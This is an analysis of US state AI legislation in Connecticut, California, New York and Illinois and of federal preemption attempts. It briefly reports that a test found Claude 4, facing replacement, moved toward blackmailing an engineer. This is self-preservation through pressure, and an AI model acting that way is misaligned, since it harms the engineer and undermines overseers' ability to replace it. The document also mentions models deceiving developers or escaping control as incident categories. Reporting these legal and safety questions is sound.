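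The employment rules cover hiring, promotion, discipline and firing, and apply to software that an employer deploys from October 1, 2027. In the earlier example, an applicant scores 62 when the cutoff is 70 because the software misread the dates of her last job. SB 5 requires the company to tell her in advance which software it uses and where its data comes from. After the rejection, the act gives her no right to the reasons, a correction or a human reviewer, all of which SB 2 would have given her in 2025. Colorado's replacement law gives her all three, with some limits, so Connecticut moved further toward relying on disclosure than Colorado did.

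Maroney told Pluribus News that the governor's office had asked him to remove the requirement to explain adverse decisions (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*). The law-firm summary *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) still lists explanations and corrections among an employer's duties, but the enacted employment sections contain neither.

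SB 5 gives employers a reason to look for bias, though a weaker one than a yearly review would. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by blaming the software, and a court may consider how well and how recently the employer tested for bias, what it found and how it responded. Suppose the software marks down long career breaks and so rejects more women. An employer that found and fixed the problem can cite this in its defense, but one that found it and did nothing has created evidence against itself. Some lawyers may therefore advise clients not to test, although an employer that never tested will have no testing to cite in its defense.

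### Objections from industry and others

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed SB 5 before its hearing in March (CCIA (2026)). When the House passed the bill, the group's state director, Megan Stokes, told Pluribus News that it was still "overly broad" and would affect customer service chats and productivity software. The first example is weak, because the companion rules exclude customer service chatbots unless companies market them as companions. Her point about productivity software is stronger, because the act's first section requires clear terms for any consumer subscription to a product that uses AI, which could include a paid note-taking app.

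NetChoice, which had also fought Virginia's bill, wrote that SB 5 would add to "an unsustainable patchwork of state laws" and that Connecticut should wait for a federal framework. In the Senate, Republican Tony Hwang warned of a "roadblock" to business success and innovation, according to CT Mirror (2026). Hwang had also opposed both versions of SB 2. Opponents made nearly the same innovation argument as in 2024, even though SB 5 placed far fewer duties on ordinary businesses.

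Winfield had been the sharpest civil-rights critic of the 2025 deletion. The Connecticut General Assembly lists him among the legislators who offered the final text of SB 5, which did not restore the deleted sections. He may have decided that the employment rules were the best he could get. Digital-rights organizations objected to a different part of the bill, arguing that social media companies would have to verify every user's age and so collect more personal data just as the state was trying to strengthen privacy.

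The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the employment section as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment", but notes that employers still have a strong incentive to test for bias.

### Why Lamont signed this one

The Senate had passed the 2025 bill by the same margin, 32–4, so Maroney already had enough votes there. He needed Lamont to drop his opposition so that the House would take up the bill.

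Removing the disputed duties helped, but it had not been enough to pass a bill in 2025. SB 5 went further by covering only employment decisions and dropping the duties to provide reasons, corrections and appeals. CT Mirror reports that it mostly avoided new requirements for the state's businesses, the issue that had stopped the earlier bills. Lamont's office had Maroney remove the required explanation, which is the clearest sign that these duties still mattered to the governor.

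Concern about children and chatbots gave legislators a new reason to act in 2026, though worry about children online was older and had not been enough to pass SB 2 the year before. Senator Saud Anwar told the Senate about a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Maroney said that 70% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot in the past month, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media*. The House had already passed a social media bill for minors in 2025 with strong bipartisan support, according to the General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on the successor bill.

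The biggest change was that Maroney added Lamont's own proposals to SB 5. They came from two bills that the governor backed, one on minors and social media and the other on a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test products under lighter rules. A veto would have blocked those measures too. Lamont's office later said that he, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney had written the law together (Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026)). Maroney had also tried to negotiate in 2024 and 2025, so his willingness to negotiate cannot fully explain why the bill succeeded. This time he also dropped the duties that Lamont disliked.

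Officials cited federal inaction. "We can no longer wait for Washington," Lamont said at the signing, though he was talking about tools that give parents more control. This is the least convincing of the four explanations. Congress had not regulated AI in 2024 or 2025 either, when Lamont argued that Connecticut should leave the matter to the federal government or a group of states. Another year of waiting may have made him less patient, but that does not account for why he accepted a requirement for notices in hiring and refused one for explanations.

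Colorado's retreat probably influenced Connecticut less than its timing suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that Colorado's narrower law helped push states away from bias audits and toward disclosure. But Maroney dropped his proposed impact assessments in May 2025, and the Connecticut House passed SB 5 the day Robert Rodriguez introduced Colorado's replacement bill. Marmor and colleagues note that the term "algorithmic discrimination" had drawn legal opposition elsewhere. Maroney had removed the term seven months before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so he was probably responding to opposition in Connecticut.

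### The section on frontier whistleblowers

SB 5 uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's frontier-safety law. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, but it does not include a model escaping human control.

In the Colorado whistleblower example, an engineer's company releases a model that gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. Connecticut's new protection would cover the engineer only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing risks of this kind. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activity poses "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A salesperson who discovered the same problem would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

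By January 1, 2027, developers above the revenue threshold must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and keep them informed about the investigation. The company's officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million in California, although he can also ask for a court order. The section gives the engineer no new right to sue, whereas Colorado's failed bill would have let her claim at least $10,000. Connecticut's section forbids any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation, so a company that fired one engineer without having any such policy could argue that it had not violated the section. FPF reads the wording as a ban on retaliation itself, which is presumably what legislators intended.

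Connecticut also does not require developers to publish a safety plan, issue transparency reports or report serious incidents to the state, which are the main duties in other states' frontier-safety laws. The whistleblower section's passage is weak evidence of whether the backlash had spread, because the section is mild and legislators never voted on it separately. Many may have supported SB 5 for its chatbot rules without giving frontier models much thought. Lamont's office did not mention the section in its long announcement of the signing.

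Even so, the section's passage is evidence against the strongest version of spillover, in which a hard fight over discrimination makes every kind of AI regulation politically impossible. Opponents had time to notice the section, because an early statement of the bill's purpose already listed internal processes for frontier developers, and the version that OLR (2026) analyzed on April 2 contained the whistleblower protections. Stokes, Hwang and NetChoice's director of policy attacked SB 5 in public, but none singled out this section in their reported comments. The governor, who had twice stopped SB 2, signed SB 5.

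Lamont's earlier objection, that Connecticut would be stricter than other states, also did not fit the new section well. California had enacted its frontier-safety law between Maroney's second and third attempts, so he could borrow its definitions and propose lighter requirements for companies that already had to comply with California's. Colorado's whistleblower bill had no such precedent in early 2025, and Polis's administration opposed it.

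The earlier defeats may still have made Maroney cautious about how much to ask of frontier developers. Marmor and colleagues describe a duty to take "immediate action to eliminate dangers", which the enacted section does not contain. Their summary uses some terms from an earlier draft, so legislators may have cut that duty before passage. If they did, the discrimination fight is one possible reason, but they may have seen little point in repeating what California already required.

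## Frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the frontier-safety bill SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, six months before Virginia's veto and eleven months before Colorado first delayed its law. The innovation argument against frontier-safety bills therefore cannot have started with either. Opponents could at most have taken it from the disputes in Connecticut and Colorado in spring 2024. In September 2025, a month after Colorado's delay, Newsom signed a lighter frontier-safety bill by the same senator. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

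### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of his next bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes SB 1047's requirements. A developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training began. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a new state board would have written guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers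 meant to train a covered model.

If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported strong resistance to the bill from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

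The innovation argument is only a small part of Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but his main complaint was that the bill regulated models based on their size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law confined to the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also did not account for whether a company used its system in "high-risk environments" or for "critical decision-making", so it would have applied strict standards to basic functions. Newsom also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating national-security risks.

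Newsom's point about critical decisions is evidence against spillover, because Colorado's law used the same test. If he had seen that law as a warning, he would probably not have faulted SB 1047 for lacking its test. But he did not mention Colorado, and may simply have wanted an argument against size thresholds.

Newsom's later choices suggest that size was not the real obstacle either. The bill he signed in 2025 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so it depended on size even more than SB 1047 did. The main change was in how much it required of developers. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener fairly complained that the veto message faulted SB 1047 both for not going far enough and for going too far.

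### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended a "trust but verify" policy, with more disclosure by companies, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations.

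SB 53 requires developers above its revenue threshold to explain in a safety plan, called a framework, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they respond if it does and how they protect the model from theft. They must then follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

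All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. They must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

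SB 53 sets no safety standard. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the company can release the model if its own framework allows this and it describes its assessment honestly. A company could owe $1 million for ignoring a strict framework but nothing for following a permissive one. Companies therefore have some reason to promise little, although a weak framework would be embarrassing because anyone can read it.

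SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions before it reached Newsom. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits in July. Amendments of September 5 removed the audits, which would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, including outside experts hired to test a company's model for dangers, lost their whistleblower protection. The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident, so a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model only if it results in death or injury.

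The committee's staff wrote that these changes were a response to opponents' concerns, and Wiener told the committee that he had also worked on them with Newsom's administration. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The Senate had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It passed the final version by 29–8, and the Assembly did so by 45–7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The eight new votes against the bill are weak evidence of a growing backlash, because the bill changed between the two Senate votes. The experts' report came out after the May vote, and Wiener then added the duties that he based on it, which the eight senators may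 have disliked.

California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53. Colorado gave its attorney general $46,190 for a law that covers far more companies.

### The same state's bills on automated decisions

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly committee that handled SB 53, has tried for years to pass a law much like Colorado's. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments and barred companies from using AI tools that discriminated. By the end of August the bill covered only employment, and she shelved it without a final vote. The legislature passed SB 1047 that same month.

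Her next bill, AB 1018, would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when automated systems were used in important decisions about them, such as hiring, leases or school admissions. The bill passed the Assembly 50–16 in June 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). On the last day of the session in September, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters (2025). The staff analysis of SB 53 lists nine organizations opposed to it, four of which would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill further.

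Wiener formally asked to shelve AB 1018 the day after the Assembly passed SB 53, according to FastDemocracy. He had voted for AB 1018 in committee, and Bauer-Kahan praised SB 53 at its last hearing. The main sponsors of the two kinds of bill in California were allies, but only SB 53 became law that year.

The third bill, SB 7, covered automated decisions in the workplace. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 7 would require notices from any business that used even the most innocuous software. Critics had made much the same objection to Colorado's law, but it does not apply to SB 53, which covers only a few frontier developers.

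At least one Republican drew the same distinction. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted on SB 7 and SB 53 at the same hearing. Its vice chair, Diane Dixon, voted against SB 7 and for SB 53, according to the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). Another member, Carl DeMaio, voted against SB 7 and did not vote on SB 53. Two members are a small sample, but if they were hostile to AI regulation in general, they would have voted against both bills.

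California's privacy agency was also writing rules on automated decisions. In April 2025, Newsom urged the agency to narrow them because of their cost to business, and it did. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgment. They do not apply if our 200-person company has a manager who studies each résumé and has real authority to overrule the software. Virginia's vetoed bill had a similar gap.

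By August 2026 AB 1018 had shrunk as well. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a statement by the Orange County Business Council, explains that the latest amendments removed the impact assessments and third-party audits. The remaining requirements were mostly documentation from developers, plus explanations and corrections for people who had received an adverse decision. The deadline for certain notices went from five days to 30, the same as in Colorado's replacement law of three months earlier. Bauer-Kahan may have used that law as a model, but three years of opposition in California could alone explain the retreat. The Council still opposed the bill, citing the cost to small and midsize businesses and the risk of "a patchwork of obligations". On August 30, the day before the session ended, AB 1018 was still waiting for a Senate vote. It was not among the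 four workplace AI laws that California's union federation celebrated a month later.

One of those four was SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, over the opposition of the California Chamber of Commerce (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result and the worker must receive a notice (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). On the same day, Newsom signed a rule for software that helps doctors make clinical decisions. Developers of this software must take reasonable steps to reduce "known or predictable bias" (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). This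 requirement is close to the duty of reasonable care that Colorado had just abandoned, but it covers only one industry.

Newsom resisted rules about biased AI that would apply to almost every business but accepted narrower ones for firing and medicine, so his record does not show a general aversion to such rules.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month after the attempt to amend Colorado's law failed. Alex Bores's bill was tougher than SB 53 in most respects. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation of the transparency rules could cost $10 million and a repeat $30 million.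 The bill also forbade companies to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the penalties by 90%.

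New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. California's legislators had removed a similar power from SB 53, which would originally have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer. Now the California Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, New York's regulator may be able to respond sooner, though it cannot change thresholds set in the statute.

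### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, also a Democrat, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Senate had passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to NBC News figures cited by the website Anintent. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) confirms that the House vote was unanimous. By contrast, Virginia's legislators had divided almost entirely by party over their discrimination bill.

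Illinois's main addition to the California model is a yearly audit. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an independent auditor has to confirm that the company complies with its own safety framework. If a company released a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, in violation of its framework, California's attorney general might learn of it only from a whistleblower or after an accident, while the Illinois auditor should find it within a year or so. The auditor could not object if the framework allowed the release.

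| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same as California | Modeled on California and New York |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | Publish a safety framework; do not release unreasonably risky models | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit |
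| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Final votes | Senate 29–8, Assembly 45–7 | Both houses, June 2025 | Both houses, by March 2026 | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |
| Start | January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

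Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer could avoid a state's law by not doing business there, but giving up that much of the US market would cost far more than an audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine both conclude that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice.

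### Whether opponents cited Colorado

Newsom did not mention Colorado in his 2024 veto message or his 2025 signing message. Nobody mentioned it at the last committee hearing on SB 53, and it does not appear in the opposition arguments that legislative staff reproduced in their analyses. By September 2025, opponents could have made good use of events in Colorado and Virginia. Adam Kovacevich's Chamber of Progress had cited Colorado's regrets about its law when opposing Virginia's bill that spring, but its letter against SB 53, reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, does not repeat the comparison.

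The letter did make the innovation argument at length, warning that vague definitions of risk "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad" and that paperwork would divert startups from innovation. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that the final bill does not contain. It recommended instead a threshold based on capabilities, "deployment context, and specific use cases". Virginia's discrimination bill had regulated specific uses, and Kovacevich had opposed that bill too. A group that objects to regulating AI both by size and by use probably objects to most AI regulation, regardless of what happened in Colorado.

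The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a more detailed joint letter. They asked for stronger trade-secret protection and at least 60 days for companies to fix violations before facing a penalty. Both issues had also divided Colorado's task force, but businesses make these requests in almost any regulatory fight. Their main complaint was that SB 53 covered too few companies, because they argued that a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can also build a dangerous model. Business groups had made the opposite complaint about the discrimination bills, which they said covered too many small companies.

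Dixon asked at the September hearing how legislators could know that SB 53 would not stifle innovation. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction than his bill. He reminded the committee of SB 1047 but never contrasted SB 53 with a discrimination law. This hearing, too, therefore provides no direct evidence that frontier-safety bills benefited from looking modest next to Colorado's law.

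These records cover only the public argument in California, and lobbyists may have cited Colorado in private. Extending the finding to New York and Illinois would require the same check of hearings and opposition letters there. Hochul's stated complaint about specificity resembles complaints about phrases such as "substantial factor", but critics often call new laws vague, and her solution was to copy a frontier-safety law from another state.

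### How much the innovation argument weakened the laws

A frontier-safety law can pass and still lose much of its content. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the state punish a company for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and its maximum fines are far smaller. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. The RAISE Act was cut back in a similar way between its passage and its amendment.

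The innovation argument probably helped shape SB 53. Newsom presented it as a law that would "both boost innovation and protect public safety", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The announcement repeated a statistic he had used in his 2024 veto message to explain his caution, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This time he used it to show that the industry was thriving in a state that regulates. He seems to have accepted the innovation argument as a reason to regulate lightly, but not as a reason to avoid regulating altogether.

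The argument that regulation drives companies away was not especially strong in this case. Joe Patterson, another committee member, asked how California could apply its law to companies elsewhere. Wiener replied that the law applies to anyone doing business in the state, so it gives companies no reason to move their offices. Even the earlier penalty of $10 million was only 2% of $500 million in revenue, hardly enough to drive a company out of its largest market. The better objections were about details, for example that a developer may not know all the facts 15 days after an incident, or that published safety information could help criminals.

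The failure of SB 1047 is enough to explain why SB 53 was less prescriptive, without the dispute over hiring software. Wiener had written both bills, and the governor who vetoed the first was still in office. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that the new bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

Algorithmic-discrimination and frontier-safety laws both moved from duties to prevent harm toward duties to disclose. Connecticut dropped its duty of care in May 2025, California enacted a disclosure law for frontier models that September, and Colorado replaced its law the following May. The simplest explanation is that governors will sign disclosure requirements when industry objects to stricter ones. That would make the laws similar even if neither fight influenced the other.

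In Colorado, the argument that state rules would form a patchwork was a reason to delay the state's law. New York legislators could answer the same argument by copying the text of a moderate law that California had already passed, though doing so weakened the RAISE Act. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws in the same month that Governor Hochul signed the act, and the federal threat may have made a common standard more attractive.

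Illinois made audits mandatory less than a year after California removed them from SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up voluntary safety assessments of AI models by state-recognized organizations. A voluntary assessment is much weaker than a required audit, but it moves California back toward what its experts recommended. Illinois's law is newer than California's and is the strictest of the three states', which suggests that the backlash is not steadily weakening frontier-safety laws.

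### Why the laws passed during the backlash

The small number of companies covered is probably the most important reason. An Orange County clinic that uses AI to screen applicants had to worry about AB 1018 but could ignore SB 53. That explains much of the difference between 70 opponents and nine. It also fits the legislature's decisions in two consecutive years, when it passed Wiener's frontier bills and left Bauer-Kahan's bills unfinished. SB 7 is an exception, because it covered ordinary employers and still reached Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its narrow coverage, so coverage explains the legislature's decisions better than the governor's.

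Support from AI developers may have mattered more to the governors. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and its main competitors already did, and that without a law they might cut back on safety to keep up with one another. OpenAI had resisted SB 1047, but both companies publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Trade groups still criticized the bill over liability, standards and the effect on open-source software. A trade group will struggle to convince a governor that a law will drive companies away when the companies that have to comply say it is tolerable.

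However, developers had also supported some discrimination bills. Microsoft and IBM backed Connecticut's 2024 bill, and Workday welcomed Colorado's law. Their support did not end the opposition, because employers and banks that would use the software also objected. Frontier-safety laws hardly affect those businesses. Developers also support frontier-safety laws partly because the laws were weakened. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving out what it had disliked in SB 1047.

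SB 53 also starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which offered something to people who might otherwise have been indifferent to the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that Stanford had 300 of the chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Bauer-Kahan called CalCompute the one part everyone should agree on, and more than one college campus had already asked Wiener if they could host it. CalCompute gave supporters a pro-innovation argument of their own, although SB 1047 had included the same plan.

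Alarm about new models also helped. The staff analysis of SB 53 described an MIT exercise in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 model, facing replacement, moved toward blackmailing an engineer. Announcing the signing of SB 813 a year later, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful systems "pose real threats to humanity", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Discrimination bills had no comparable series of new warnings, since Amazon had found bias in its résumé software back in 2015. But in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had already agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, so alarm probably did more for the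 audits of 2026 than for SB 53.

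## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Frontier-safety laws were easier to pass in the states partly because clinics, banks and ordinary employers did not have to comply with them. Congress could remove that advantage by overriding state laws on hiring software and frontier models in a single provision. Republicans have tried to pass such a provision since May 2025, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that cited Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law as its example of a bad state law. Congress has not passed any version. The first proposal would have blocked both kinds of law for ten years, while the most detailed draft of 2026 would override the frontier-safety laws and leave hiring laws in place.

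### What the ten-year moratorium would have blocked

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax cuts and spending changes. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), rated how likely the wording was to void particular state laws.

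The bill defined an automated decision system as software that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The résumé software in the earlier example closely fits this definition. A moratorium meant only for chatbots and frontier models would not have needed this category, so the drafters probably had laws like Colorado's in mind, although they may also have been targeting state privacy rules on automated decisions.

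Under three exceptions in the House text, states could keep laws whose main purpose was to help people adopt AI, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and provisions that imposed criminal liability. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* describes the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI. Colorado's 2024 law specifically targeted AI and relied on civil penalties, so none of the exceptions would have applied. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary civil-rights law. Haykel also rated a 2024 Illinois law as likely to be voided. That law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it.

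The moratorium would have stopped frontier-safety laws just as completely. Haykel names California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of what it would curb. No state had yet enacted a frontier-safety law, but Newsom signed SB 53 that September. If Congress had passed the House version in July, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to copy it. Cities could not have enforced their AI rules either. Hung (2026) discusses a Portland ordinance whose future the moratorium put in doubt.

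The AI moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting a federal law in their place. Carnegie Endowment (2025) research on earlier technologies found that Congress does not typically do this. *AI Federalism* (2025), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, discusses a partial exception, the deregulation of airlines in 1978. Congress forbade states to regulate airlines' "rates, routes, or services" because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better, but states kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. The AI moratorium was broader, closer to a ban on every state law about airplanes.

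Bullock acknowledges an argument for acting early, that a bad law can become hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to it. Colorado doesn't fit this argument well, because the state replaced its law before it applied.

### The Senate vote

Republican leaders were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but limits it to budget matters. The office of John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, predicted in May that the Senate would remove the moratorium for this reason, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*. In the June 5 version, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal broadband subsidies, which states would have lost if they regulated AI. A later compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and called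 it a "temporary pause".

The Senate's approach would probably have hurt some states more than others. California could have given up the subsidies and passed SB 53 anyway, but a state that badly needed rural broadband would have found it harder to refuse the money.

Forty state attorneys general opposed the House version, and more than 260 state legislators condemned the idea as "reckless", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat to drafting flaws and procedural problems, including vague language that covered more than Cruz's team publicly claimed. The 99 must have included some senators who supported preemption, so the vote is better evidence that support for this version had collapsed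 than that the Senate rejected the idea.

In the moratorium debate, Colorado's law came up mostly as something worth saving. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) presents it as a prominent example of comprehensive state regulation and warns that the moratorium would halt oversight of privacy and civil rights. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Congress would block Colorado's law along with laws that hold AI companies liable for catastrophic damage. A list of state AI laws on the Senate Commerce Committee's website includes a Colorado-style duty to prevent discrimination alongside bans on rent-setting software, which the list describes as letting landlords collude.

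Cruz reportedly argued more generally that continued state regulation would impede the market's growth. He could have made the same argument without Colorado's law, because states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

### Polis supports a pause and Weiser opposes it

Colorado's own governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium. In May 2025 a spokeswoman told KUNC that he favored overriding state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". His office added that ideally the pause would be shorter than ten years. Polis had wanted federal preemption since at least May 2024, when he wrote in his signing letter for Colorado's AI law that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers from discrimination by AI. He held this view before the law ran into trouble, though its troubles gave him a stronger reason to press it.

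Polis's support for the moratorium illustrates how a complaint about one kind of AI law can spill over to others. His statement to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, was about a national policy on "AI consumer protection". But the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on bioweapons and runaway models, which have little to do with how a company treats its customers. He may not have minded, since his administration had testified against the frontier whistleblower bill two months earlier.

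The Reason Foundation supported Polis's concern about a patchwork of state laws. It estimated that California rules similar to Colorado's would cost each company around $20,000 in the first year, and asked readers to imagine the cost if more states added their own. Ten such laws would cost a company $200,000 if it had to start from scratch each time. The patchwork argument would be stronger if the states had written conflicting rules, but legislators built these bills from a shared template, so much of an impact assessment written for Colorado would have worked in Virginia too.

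Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser opposed the moratorium, although he also wanted to delay his state's law. He and 39 other attorneys general called a ten-year ban "a huge mistake". Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, called it "crazy" and said states should be able to try safeguards that others could copy.

Weiser explained his position more fully in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, which he sent before Trump signed the December order. He criticized his own state's law for imposing costs on those who use AI in hiring. He thought the best federal framework would override state law in most areas, if it was strong and let state attorneys general enforce it. He rejected a broad ban with nothing to replace the state rules. If a state passes a bad law, he wrote, the answer is to improve it rather than stop every state from protecting consumers.

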